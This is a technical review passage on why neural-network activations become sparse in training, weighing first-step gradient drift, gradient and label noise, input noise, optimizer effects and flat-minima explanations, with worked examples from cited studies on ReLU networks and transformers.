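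The theorem is even less informative about neurons that switch off late in training. As training continues, the output vector of a useful neuron starts to point towards the targets. The term $-v_i\cdot y$ then becomes negative and pushes the neuron's activation up. How many neurons stay active depends on the balance between the terms, which the theorem does not determine. Explanations for sparsity at this stage usually involve noise or a preference for flat minima.

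### Neurons stay active when they help to fit the data

Li and colleagues examined the balance between fitting the data and switching neurons off in networks with one hidden layer. They varied the layer's width from 32 to 131,072 neurons and trained each network on one of three datasets: 60,000 images of handwritten digits, a fixed set of 60,000 random images with random labels, or an endless supply of random image-label pairs.

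With real digits, all the networks could fit the data, and wider ones had a lower share of active neurons. With the fixed random set, the share was low in networks too narrow to fit the data, higher in those wide enough to memorize it, and lower again in much wider ones. With endless random data, accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing, and almost no neurons were active.

These results make sense if training switches off neurons that don't help reduce the loss. A network just large enough to memorize its data needs many of its neurons for each example, while a much larger one can use a smaller share. When there is nothing to learn, the best output is the same for every input, and active neurons only make the output vary. Nearly perfect sparsity can therefore mean that a layer represents nothing about its input.

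For endless random data, the theorem's reasoning can be extended beyond the first step. Multiplying each neuron's gradient by its activation and adding up the results gives

$$\sum_i\sigma(p_i)\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i}=\lVert f\rVert^2-f\cdot y ,$$

where $f=V\sigma(p)$ is the output. If every label is new, independent of the image and zero on average, then $f\cdot y$ averages to zero throughout training. Shrinking all the activations together always reduces the expected loss, whatever $V$ has become. (Real class labels do not average to zero, but a constant added to the output can account for their average.) With learnable labels, $f\cdot y$ grows as the network improves, and the downward pressure weakens.

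The same type of data had a different effect on the vision transformer, whose middle layers became denser than in normal training. The later layers may learn to make little use of the middle layers' output. The middle neurons would then hardly affect the loss, so training would do little to switch them off. Li and colleagues' experiments do not test this explanation, but the contrast shows that results for one hidden layer may not apply to every layer of a transformer.

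Sparsity doesn't seem to depend on a particular optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Li and colleagues trained their single-layer networks with Adam, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and SGD with momentum. They could not train T5 or ViT effectively with SGD, so they compared it with Adam in ResNets. Adam produced sparser activations in some layers and about the same level in others. However, the SGD models had higher training accuracy (69.3% against 67.8% in ResNet-18, and 78.5% against 75.0% in ResNet-50), so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the optimizer.

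Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, isn't necessary for sparsity either. The small language model in *Bug or Feature²* was trained without weight decay, mostly with Muon, and 89% of its pre-activations were still negative.

Li and colleagues found that larger learning rates, which make each training step larger, made their single-layer networks sparser. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it gives the average direction of the first step, which is the same for any learning rate. Larger steps increase the random fluctuations that come from training on a different batch of examples each time, and these fluctuations may themselves switch neurons off.

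## Does noise in training switch neurons off?

Noise from the random choice of training examples, wrong labels or perturbed inputs can make ReLU networks sparser. But most of the evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers, and it is doubtful that noise is the main reason language models become sparse.

The most detailed account concerns SGD, which estimates the gradient at each step from a few randomly chosen examples, whereas full gradient descent averages over the whole training set. The random error in this estimate makes SGD's path noisy. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) argue in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that a large learning rate, or step size, keeps this noise strong for long enough to simplify the network. They prove the first part of the argument for any network, but the later parts have been proved only for very simple models.

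### The noise follows the loss

Suppose the training set has $n$ examples and the network's output $f(x)$ is a single number. Let $r_i=f(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on example $i$. When SGD picks example $s$, it changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$-\eta\,r_s\,\nabla_\theta f(x_s),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Full gradient descent would use the average of $r_i\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ over all the examples instead. It would make exactly the same change as SGD if, for this one step, we added the following noise to the labels:

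$$\xi_s=(1-n)\,r_s,\qquad \xi_i=r_i\ \text{ for } i\neq s .$$

With these labels, the error is zero on every example except $s$, where it is $n$ times its true size. Suppose four examples have errors of 1, −2, 0.5 and 0, and SGD picks the first. The noisy labels turn the errors into 4, 0, 0 and 0, and averaging over the four examples gives SGD's update.

The noise averages to zero over the random choice of $s$, and its mean squared size is $2n(n-1)$ times the training loss. The noise in SGD therefore fades as the network fits its training data but persists if the loss stays high.

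### Large steps hold the loss up

A network large enough to fit its training set can reach a loss near zero if the steps are small, and the noise then disappears. Large steps can carry the weights past the lowest point to the other side of the loss valley, and the loss then levels off well above zero.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove this for a model with a single weight $\theta$, which predicts $x\theta^2$ when the right answer is $x$. The correct weight is 1, and each step replaces $\theta$ with

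$$\theta+\gamma\,\theta\,(1-\theta^2),\qquad \gamma=\eta x^2 .$$

Starting from 0.8, steps with $\gamma=0.5$ give 0.944, then 0.995, and soon reach 1. Steps with $\gamma=1.2$ give 1.146, 0.716, 1.135 and 0.743, and keep alternating above and below 1. The proof covers any mixture of training examples for which $\gamma$ stays between 1 and 1.25.

Levelling off in deep networks is an empirical observation, and producing it can take some tuning. In some experiments, no constant step size produced it, so Andriushchenko and colleagues increased the step size gradually.

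### How noise could shrink a neuron's activity

There is a proof that persistent noise simplifies diagonal linear networks, which compute $f(x)=\sum_j u_jv_jx_j$. These are linear models in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. The gradient for $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$ and vice versa, so the noise is large when the weights are large and vanishes when they are zero.

Suppose a noisy step adds $\varepsilon v_j$ to $u_j$ and $\varepsilon u_j$ to $v_j$, for a random $\varepsilon$. This multiplies $u_j+v_j$ by $1+\varepsilon$ and $u_j-v_j$ by $1-\varepsilon$. A step with $\varepsilon=0.1$ followed by one with $\varepsilon=-0.1$ multiplies both by 0.99. After 500 such pairs of steps, both are below 1% of their original size, and so are $u_j$ and $v_j$. The gradient restores the coefficients needed to fit the data, while the others keep shrinking.

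Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved a version of this in 2022 for a closely related process, assuming that the data are sufficient to identify a sparse solution. Unnecessary coefficients shrink exponentially fast, while the others stay near their correct values. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the prediction on 80 examples with 200 inputs each, of which only 20 mattered. With large steps, both SGD and full gradient descent levelled off at a high loss. SGD found a sparse solution, but full gradient descent found a much less sparse one, so large steps without randomness were not enough to produce a similarly sparse solution.

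For other networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that noise shrinks the gradient features, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output, neuron $j$ contributes the following to their total squared size:

$$\sum_{x}\Big[\sigma(k_j\cdot x)^2+v_j^2\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathbf 1(k_j\cdot x>0)\Big].$$

The sum runs over the training examples, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Both terms are zero when the neuron is inactive, so being active on fewer examples makes the sum smaller. The second term is as large for a barely active neuron as for a strongly active one, whereas the average push at initialization shrinks as an activation approaches zero. A penalty for being active at all could therefore explain why neurons switch off instead of only getting weaker.

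But smaller weights would also reduce the sum, so the conjecture, even if true, does not guarantee sparsity. In one small experiment, with 100 neurons and 12 training points, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the simplification came from zero activations, not zero weights. They also simulated training with and without the noise in several small networks, and the neurons' activity became sparse only with the noise.

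### Step size in image networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured sparsity in larger networks with a *feature sparsity coefficient*, where "feature" means a neuron rather than a feature in the sense of the sparse-feature picture. The coefficient is the average share of a layer's activations that are nonzero and distinct, counting two neurons as one if the correlation between their activations is at least 0.95. Suppose six of a layer's ten neurons are active on an input, and three of those six are near copies of one another. The activation ratio on that input is 60%, but the coefficient is 40% because the three copies count as one.

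They trained DenseNet-100, a convolutional network, on three image datasets without weight decay. Near the end of the network, the coefficient was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. The coefficient fell gradually until they reduced the step size. The small-step networks also generalized worse. On CIFAR-100, in the simpler of two training setups, their test error was about 60%, compared with 35% for the large-step networks.

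The coefficient can't exceed the activation ratio, so at least half the neurons were active in the small-step networks. In the large-step networks, the activation ratio could be well above 20% if many neurons were near copies of one another. The coefficient alone does not show how much of the difference comes from neurons switching off and how much from neurons becoming alike.

The DenseNet experiments also varied the step size, not the noise itself, and larger steps may change a network in other ways. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues also found sparser activations with large learning rates in image and synthetic classification tasks (*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, 2025). These networks relied less on misleading cues, such as the background of a photograph. The researchers link this benefit to confident mistakes on training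 examples where the cue points to the wrong class, a more specific effect than general noise.

*Bug or Feature²* offers an explanation that doesn't involve noise. If the average gradient pushes weights in a negative direction early in training, larger steps will push them further in that direction. In a simple network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and momentum made the weights move further in the first 100 steps. This is weak support, because the measurement counts movement in both directions.

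The timing of sparsity helps distinguish the two explanations. An early drift should produce most of the sparsity quickly, while noise should produce it slowly, for as long as the loss stays high. The activation ratio fell gradually in DenseNet, which fits noise better. In T5 and Modded-NanoGPT, most of the fall happened early, which fits drift better.

### Wrong labels

In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues (2021) deliberately added noise to the labels. Each time an example came up, they replaced its label with a random one with probability $p$. The network could not memorize these labels because they kept changing.

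In one experiment, a network with 240 hidden neurons was trained to tell whether a point lay on the surface of a 60-dimensional cube or of a smaller cube inside it. Without label noise, about 94 neurons were active on a typical input. With label noise at $p=0.2$, about 47 were, and the test error fell from 49% to 21%. In a network with 600 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the share of active neurons fell from 50% to 25% during training without label noise. With $p=0.1$, it ended at 6%.

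Part of the explanation is a theorem about weights. Take a single linear neuron with weights $w$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1. If the neuron's prediction has the wrong sign, a simple SGD step changes the squared length of $w$ by

$$2\eta\,y\,(w\cdot x)+\eta^2\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is negative because the prediction and the label have opposite signs, and it outweighs the second when $\eta$ is small. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, in binary classification, the same holds for every layer of a ReLU network without separate bias terms. Wrong labels make the prediction and the label disagree more often, so they tend to shrink the weights.

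However, shrinking a neuron's input weights does not switch it off, because multiplying them by a positive number does not change the sign of the pre-activation. Something else has to push the pre-activation below zero. When Cornacchia and colleagues trained networks on purely random labels, the bias terms did this by falling steadily until almost no input activated any neuron. Without biases, and with inputs spread symmetrically around zero, the weights shrank towards zero but neurons stayed active on some inputs. This is because a neuron without a bias that is inactive on $x$ is active on $-x$, unless its pre-activation is exactly zero.

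Noise can switch neurons off even in a model without bias terms. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that in a simplified model of this kind, whose inputs have no negative entries, training on purely random labels switches off every neuron if the learning rate is high enough. With a very low rate, about half of the neurons stay active on each input. The theorem does not apply directly to T5, which also lacks biases, because its token vectors can have negative entries.

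It is less clear how much of the effect of label noise comes from randomness. Cornacchia and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20 with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Smoothing reduced the share of active neurons in the last hidden layer from 46.9% to 27.5%, at nearly the same accuracy. Label smoothing has the same average effect on the cross-entropy gradient as random labels, but its targets don't fluctuate, so the softer target must explain at least part of the sparsity. Random labels produced even sparser activations, so the fluctuations probably add to the effect.

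### Noisy inputs

In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added random noise to a network's inputs. They mostly studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The network had to reconstruct the original image, or a vector representing it, from the noisy version.

An inactive neuron can block noise. Suppose the noise changes a neuron's pre-activation by a random amount with standard deviation $s$. If the pre-activation would otherwise be zero, ReLU removes the negative fluctuations and keeps the positive ones, so the average activation is about $0.4s$ instead of zero. If the pre-activation would otherwise be $2s$ below zero, the average activation is less than $0.01s$, and if it would be $2s$ above zero, nearly all the noise passes through. So a neuron that contributes nothing useful on an input does the least harm when its pre-activation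 is far below zero.

Bricken and colleagues show that, with noise in training, the expected error is lower when neurons respond strongly to a specific pattern and their pre-activations are otherwise well below zero. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise along with the signal. In their experiments, more noise led to more negative biases and fewer active neurons, at first without any dead neurons. The sparsity remained after they removed the noise.

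They also tested small language models based on GPT-2, with three blocks, which they trained on Wikipedia text. They added noise just before each MLP layer for the first 200,000 steps, then removed it. With a noise level of 3, the share of active neurons was lower in every layer than in a model without noise:

| MLP layer | Without noise | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | 6% |
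| Second | 18% | 2% |
| Third | 30% | 13% |

There were no dead neurons and no significant loss of performance. Noise can therefore make a transformer much sparser, but 70% to 83% of the neurons were already inactive without it. The added noise doesn't explain most of the sparsity in these models, though some other kind of noise may have been acting on them.

One possible source of noise is interference between features in superposition, which a negative pre-activation could block just as it blocks other noise. This would link sparse neuron activations to the idea that features are sparse, but it is speculative. Interference depends on the input, whereas the noise Bricken and colleagues used did not.

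Results from sigmoid networks provide some evidence against input noise as the general cause of sparsity. A sigmoid neuron can block noise with a very low or very high pre-activation, because its output is flat at both ends. As this predicts, Bricken and colleagues found that noise did not make sigmoid networks sparse. In the BERT models of Li and colleagues, however, pre-activations moved down with sigmoid, as they did with GELU. Resistance to noise does not explain why they moved down rather than up.

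### Does this apply to language models?

Gradient noise is more persistent in language models than in the networks in the SGD account. Andriushchenko and colleagues assume that the network could fit its training set perfectly, so that only large steps keep the loss high. A language model can't predict text perfectly, because many passages have several plausible continuations. Its loss therefore stays well above zero and its gradients stay noisy, whatever the step size. In this respect, pretraining resembles training with label noise.

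But the theory describes how noise selects one solution among many that fit the data equally well. A language model that sees most of its text only once does not fit that text perfectly, so training can still reduce the loss. Noise could still favour inactive neurons, but the weight changes that reduce the loss could counteract this effect.

Language models are also trained with a different learning rate schedule from the DenseNet experiments. In those experiments, a long phase with large steps made the network sparser, and reducing the step size then let it fit the data. Language models usually reduce the learning rate gradually over much of the run, so the two phases are less distinct. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that simplification and fitting can then happen at the same time.

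The optimizer is a bigger obstacle. Adam and its variants divide a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. In a diagonal linear network, the noise in the gradient of $u_j$ is proportional to $v_j$, which is why small coefficients tend to stay small. Adam divides by a quantity that is also proportional to $v_j$, so the noise in its updates does not shrink with the weights, and the proof for SGD does not carry over. Part of the mechanism still applies to ReLU neurons, because a neuron that is inactive on a whole batch has zero gradient, and rescaling can't change that.

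Adam may also switch neurons off because its running average of gradients can keep moving a neuron's weights in the same direction after the neuron stops activating and its gradient becomes zero. At the common setting, the average retains 90% of its value from one step to the next, so the leftover movement adds up to about nine ordinary steps. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this effect caused the dead neurons that appeared late in their Adam runs. By contrast, a network trained using plain SGD with a low learning rate and large batches could learn to remove noise from image vectors with about half of its neurons still active.

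*Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* compares optimizers in small ReLU transformers trained on artificial five-letter strings. The strings are short enough to test every possible input, so a neuron counted as dead is inactive on all of them. With Adam and AdamW, the share of dead neurons rose in jumps that coincided with spikes in the loss. RMSprop, which also rescales gradients, was unstable and led to more dead neurons. SGD with momentum produced neither spikes nor an increase in dead neurons.

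This result makes it hard to apply the SGD account to transformers unchanged. It is not decisive, because the comparison counts dead neurons, and a layer can have a very low activation ratio with no dead neurons, as T5's first encoder layer does. SGD might also behave differently at a higher learning rate.

Evidence about learning rates and batch sizes in language models is mixed. In Wild and Anderson's transformer, a higher peak learning rate left fewer first-layer neurons in use, up to a point. Noise could explain this, but so could early drift. If noise switches neurons off, larger batches should lead to denser layers when other settings stay the same, because they average out more of the noise. Luo and colleagues' largest ReLU model used much larger batches than their smallest, yet the two models' activation ratios approached almost the same limit. This is only weak evidence against a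 strong effect of noise, because the models also differed in size.

A better test would be to train the same ReLU language model with several batch sizes, keeping the learning rate and the number of steps fixed. Larger batches would mean training on more text, which should make the models slightly sparser according to the Sparsing Law. If they turned out denser, the likely reason would be that larger batches reduce gradient noise.

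## Does a preference for flat minima make activations sparse?

A preference for flat minima may contribute to sparsity, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause. In a ReLU network, the number of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by another quantity. But in the vision transformers where researchers tracked both flatness and sparsity, the network became less flat by this measure while its activations became sparser.

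### What flatness is and why training might favour it

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Near a minimum at zero, the loss for a single weight $\theta$ is roughly $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. With many weights, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A lower value of either means a flatter minimum.

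Large steps favour flat minima even without noise. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $(1-\eta h)\theta$, which approaches zero only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$. If $\eta=0.1$, a curvature of 15 multiplies $\theta$ by −0.5 at each step, so the weight shrinks towards zero, while a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weight moves further from zero. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, use the general version of this rule, in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian can be at most $2/\eta$. They note that gradient descent often operates close to this limit in practice.

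Noise gives a second reason to expect flat minima. If random noise with variance $s^2$ disturbs each weight independently, the expected loss near a minimum rises by about $\tfrac12 s^2\operatorname{tr}(H)$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The same noise therefore raises the loss more at a sharp minimum, and it can move the weights out of one. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that Adam also escapes sharp minima, though more slowly than SGD. This evidence matters for transformers, which are usually trained with Adam, because the proof that noise simplifies diagonal linear networks does not apply to Adam.

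Inactive neurons make a minimum flatter because they don't respond to small disturbances. If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is well below zero on some input, slightly changing its incoming or outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output on that input. Changing an active neuron's weights usually does. Peng and colleagues extend this reasoning to noise in the weights of early layers, which also disturbs the vectors that enter later layers. Inactive neurons in those later layers don't pass the disturbance on.

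### Training for flatness directly

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that seeks flat minima on purpose. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\ell\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta)\rVert}\right).$$

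For small $\rho$, this is approximately gradient descent on $\ell+\rho\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert$, so SAM penalizes large gradients as well as large losses.

Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, worked out what this penalty does to a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single output. Let $r$ be the error on an example $x$, and let $p_j$ and $v_j$ be the pre-activation and output weight of neuron $j$. With squared-error loss, the length of the gradient is $|r|\,G$, where

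$$G^2=\sum_j\Big[\sigma(p_j)^2+v_j^2\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathbf 1(p_j>0)\Big].$$

This is the sum that, according to the SGD conjecture, gradient noise shrinks, here for a single example. Besides strengthening the ordinary gradient, the penalty changes each pre-activation by

$$-\eta\rho\,\frac{|r|}{G}\,\sigma(p_j)\,\lVert x\rVert^2 ,$$

which is negative for every active neuron.

The penalty's effect is small but consistent. Suppose two neurons have activations 2 and 1 and output weights of 1 and −1, $x$ has length 1, the error is 1, and both $\eta$ and $\rho$ are 0.1. The penalty lowers the two pre-activations by about 0.008 and 0.004, while the ordinary gradient changes each by 0.1. But the ordinary gradient's effect changes direction when the error changes sign, so it can cancel out over many examples, while the penalty always lowers the pre-activations.

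This push is proportional to the neuron's activation, so it weakens as the neuron approaches zero, like the push in Li and colleagues' theorem about the first training step. Unlike that push, it acts throughout training, as long as there is some error. The second term in $G^2$, the penalty for being active at all, doesn't help gradient descent switch neurons off here, because it stays constant until the neuron crosses zero and so its derivative with respect to the pre-activation is zero.

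Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the mechanism on a network with 100 hidden neurons, trained to imitate a network with three. They used SAM for the first half of training and then turned it off. At the largest setting, $\rho=0.6$, only 10 of the 100 neurons were active on any of the 20 training examples. The weights were larger than without SAM, so shrinking weights do not explain why the other neurons were inactive. This result moves the network towards the imaginary layer B described at the start, in which the same few neurons are used for every input. It is not evidence that different inputs use different small sets of neurons.

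SAM had a weaker effect in deep networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted a neuron as active if it reached at least 5% of the largest activation on at least one training example. With $\rho=0.6$, the share of active neurons in the last block fell from 100% to 77%, but the values of $\rho$ that improved accuracy were usually much lower, between 0.05 and 0.2.

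In a GELU vision transformer fine-tuned to match images with captions, SAM did not reduce the number of active neurons. It did confine the activations to fewer dimensions, but mainly through the attention layers. This is evidence against a general link between flatness and sparse MLP layers, but it isn't conclusive. The count could miss neurons that became active on fewer tokens but still fired on some, and the model had been pretrained without SAM.

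### Flat solutions with rarely active neurons

Liang and colleagues found that flatness can lead more directly to rare activation in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. When they trained these networks by gradient descent with a large learning rate, many neurons developed large weights but were active on very few training examples. They call this "neural shattering" because the neurons divide the dataset into small pieces.

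This is because flatness depends on the curvature averaged over the whole training set. When the network fits its data well, a neuron with output weight $v_j$ contributes roughly $v_j^2\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the trace of the Hessian for each example $x$ on which it is active, and nothing for the others. A neuron with an output weight of 10 that is active on 1% of examples contributes about as much as a neuron with an output weight of 1 that is always active. In a high-dimensional space, it is easy to find a direction that separates a few examples from the rest, so a network can fit them with large weights and still be at a flat minimum.

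These rarely active neurons were a sign of poor learning. In one experiment, the shattered network had a mean squared error of about 1.105, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with an explicit penalty on squared weights. Liang and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the error of flat solutions shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. At that rate, halving the error with 19 input dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data.

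The result supports the idea that flatness can produce neurons that are active on few inputs. It also shows that such neurons may each be fitting a handful of examples rather than responding to a meaningful property of the input. It is unclear how far this applies to transformers. They have many layers, and developers often train them with weight decay, which discourages the large weights that shattering requires.

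### An identity for the number of active neurons

The most detailed attempt to connect flatness with sparsity in deep networks is in Peng and colleagues' 2023 paper and its successor, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, which derives an exact equation for the average number of active neurons in a layer.

Take a ReLU layer that processes a single token with vector $x$. Neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and activation $a_i=\max(0,k_i\cdot x)$. Let $\delta_i=\partial\ell/\partial a_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with that activation. By the chain rule, the gradient for $k_i$ is $\delta_i x$ if the neuron is active and zero if it is not. Adding up the squared lengths of these gradients over all the neurons gives

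$$\sum_i\left\lVert\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial k_i}\right\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\delta_i^2 .$$

A sum equals the number of its terms times their average. Let $F$ be the left-hand side averaged over the training examples, $\bar N$ the average number of active neurons, and $M$ the average of $\lVert x\rVert^2\delta_i^2$ over all pairs of an example and a neuron that is active on it. Then

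$$F=\bar N M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar N=\frac{F}{M}.$$

The remaining step connects $F$ to flatness. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so that the cross-entropy loss is $\ell=-\log q$. For a single weight, differentiating twice gives

$$\ell''=\left(\frac{q'}{q}\right)^2-\frac{q''}{q},\qquad\text{and since }\ell'=-\frac{q'}{q},\qquad (\ell')^2=\ell''+\frac{q''}{q}.$$

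The squared gradient is therefore the curvature of the loss plus a term for the curvature of the probability. Summing over the input weights and averaging over examples turns the first term into the trace of the Hessian for those weights. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* calls the total, $F$, the "augmented flatness". The name is confusing because a higher value means a sharper loss.

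The second term vanishes on average if the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels, because the probabilities of all labels add up to one, so their second derivatives add up to zero. Peng and colleagues relied on this in 2023, and their result covered only well-trained models. It was also an inequality, in which the trace of the whole network's Hessian is at least as large as the contributions from its MLP layers.

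A small example confirms the identity. Suppose a layer has four neurons and every input has $\lVert x\rVert^2=4$.

| | Active neurons | Their values of $\delta_i$ | Squared gradient of the input weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.3 and −0.1 | 4 × (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.40 |
| Example 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 × 0.04 = 0.16 |

The average squared gradient is $F=0.28$. The three active pairs have an average $\delta_i^2$ of 0.0467, so $M=4\times0.0467=0.187$. The ratio $F/M$ is $0.28/0.187=1.5$, which is the average of the two active-neuron counts, 2 and 1.

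Suppose training halves every $\delta_i$. $F$ falls to 0.07, so the network is flatter, but $M$ also falls to a quarter of its value and the same neurons stay active. Suppose instead that training leaves one active neuron per example, with $\delta_i=0.6$. $F$ rises to 1.44, about five times its original value, while the average number of active neurons falls from 1.5 to 1. The identity holds in every case, so it allows a network to become flatter without becoming sparser, or the reverse.

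### Many tokens sharing the same weights

A transformer applies the same input weights to every token, so the gradients from different tokens are summed before squaring and can cancel. If two tokens have the same input vector and a neuron's $\delta_i$ is 0.3 on one and −0.3 on the other, the total gradient for that neuron's input weights is zero even though the neuron is active on both, so the single-token identity fails.

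In 2023, Peng and colleagues handled this with a weaker bound, which they say may be loose. The bound involves the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of dot products between the token vectors, and this eigenvalue is zero whenever two tokens have the same vector. They also proved a stronger result for networks trained with independent noise in the weights for each token, but ordinary training doesn't include such noise.

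The 2026 solution is to imagine a network in which each token has its own copy of the layer's weights. All the copies are equal, so the imaginary network computes exactly the same function and has the same active neurons. Each copy sees only one token, so the gradients can't cancel, and the identity holds again:

$$\bar N=\frac{\tilde F}{\text{average of }\lVert x_t\rVert^2\,\delta_{t,i}^2\text{ over active neurons}} .$$

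Here $t$ labels the tokens, $\bar N$ counts active neurons over all the tokens of an example, and $\tilde F$ is the augmented flatness of the copied network.

This restores the equation, but $\tilde F$ measures sensitivity to small disturbances that differ from token to token. The arguments that training favours flat minima apply to the weights that training changes, which the tokens share. A network could be flat in those weights because the gradients from different tokens cancel, and still have a large $\tilde F$.

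### The network gets sharper as it gets sparser

The identity also holds for an untrained network with half its neurons active, so it can't explain sparsity without measurements of how its terms change during training. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* reports these measurements for ViT-Base with ReLU, trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-1K. Augmented flatness rose during training, which means the network became sharper by this measure. The denominator rose faster, so the number of active neurons fell.

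The ImageNet model finished with 8.7% of its neurons active on test images. If it started near 50%, the denominator must have grown by a factor nearly six times the numerator's. The change in flatness alone would have made the network denser, so all of the sparsity corresponds to growth in the denominator, which combines the length of the input vectors with the loss's sensitivity to each active neuron.

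A preference for flatness could still have had an effect if augmented flatness would have risen even more without it. The $2/\eta$ rule works this way, since it limits sharpness without requiring it to fall. But the measurements don't show what would have happened without this preference, and according to the paper, there is no theoretical explanation yet for why the two quantities change as they do.

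Sparsity could also cause the rise in the denominator, rather than result from it. As training proceeds, output weights grow and start to point in useful directions, which makes the loss more sensitive to each active neuron. If other forces switch off the less useful neurons, the remaining ones will have a higher average sensitivity, which raises the denominator. The identity would hold in either case, so it can't establish which is the cause.

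The paper defends flatness as the driver of sparsity with a conjecture. Since $F=\bar N M$, training could make the network flatter by lowering either factor. In a plain multilayer network, $M$ depends on the weights and on the sparsity of the other layers. Research on small initial weights suggests that gradient descent already arranges the weights in the flattest possible way. If so, training could make the network flatter only by increasing sparsity. The paper calls this argument a sketch, and it is hard to reconcile with the measurements, in which $M$ rose greatly instead of staying near its lowest possible value.

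In 2023, Peng and colleagues tried to rule out other ways for a network to become flatter. They cited evidence that the weights of transformers grow during training, and observed this growth in vision transformers. With larger weights, the gradients that reach the neurons should not shrink. They also found that active neurons had gradients similar in size to, or larger than, those of neurons in general, so the active neurons weren't concentrated where the loss was insensitive. These observations show that the network did not become flatter in these other ways, but they are equally consistent with training not reducing this kind of sharpness at all.

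Flatness also depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. Suppose we double a ReLU neuron's input weights, along with any bias, and halve its output weights. The neuron is active on the same inputs and the network's output doesn't change. But the loss becomes half as sensitive to the neuron's activation, so the neuron's contribution to $F$ falls to a quarter of its previous value. The squared gradient of its output weights becomes four times as large. A lower augmented flatness for the input weights can therefore come from rescaling alone, without any change in sparsity.

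The timing of these changes is also hard to explain by a preference for flat minima. The argument that noise drives weights out of sharp minima is about where training eventually settles, but in the vision transformers, the ratio fell most sharply in the first epochs, when the model was far from any minimum. Later in the ImageNet-1K run, when this preference should have had more time to act, the model lost some of its sparsity.

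The paper's hypothesis is that this late loss occurs because the input vectors get shorter, which slows the growth of the denominator. Layer normalization gives each token vector a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If the factors shrink from 1 to 0.5, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ falls to a quarter. But the gradients of the input weights are proportional to $x$, so the numerator falls to a quarter too. Shortening a vector also doesn't change the sign of its dot product with $k_i$, so without a bias, shortening alone can't switch any neuron on. Shorter inputs would have to affect sparsity through later training, perhaps because the same change to $k_i$ then moves the pre-activation less.

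### Do neurons seek zero output or zero slope?

The derivation of the identity suggests that the relevant quantity may be the slope of the activation function rather than its output. For a general activation function, the gradient for neuron $i$'s input weights is $\delta_i\,\sigma'(k_i\cdot x)\,x$, which is zero when the slope $\sigma'$ is zero, whatever the neuron's output. *Derivative sparsity* is the share of neurons with zero slope on a token. (The 2023 paper called it gradient sparsity, and the 2026 paper, as with activation sparsity, uses the term for the number of neurons with a *nonzero* slope.) In a ReLU network, derivative sparsity equals activation sparsity, because ReLU's slope is zero exactly where its output is zero.

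Derivative sparsity can itself save computation. A neuron with zero slope passes no gradient back, so a program can skip it in the backward pass. If the activation function is flat at a known value $c$, the program can also skip the neuron in the forward pass by adding $c\,v_i$ to the output in advance, much as Song and colleagues do with the median values of SiLU gates.

To separate derivative sparsity from activation sparsity, *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* tested activation functions whose flat part has a nonzero output. It took a function that is zero on an interval around zero and curves away on both sides, then shifted it by 1.6 to the left or right and by 1.6 up or down, giving four versions. In all four, derivative sparsity persisted while activation sparsity disappeared.

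The paper's formula and the position it gives for the function's zero imply that the flat part extends from 0 to 3.2 when the function is shifted right and from −3.2 to 0 when it is shifted left. Neurons gathered on the flat part in both cases, so their pre-activations became mostly positive in the first and mostly negative in the second. This contradicts any account in which training always lowers pre-activations, and suggests that they fall in ReLU networks because ReLU is flat below zero.

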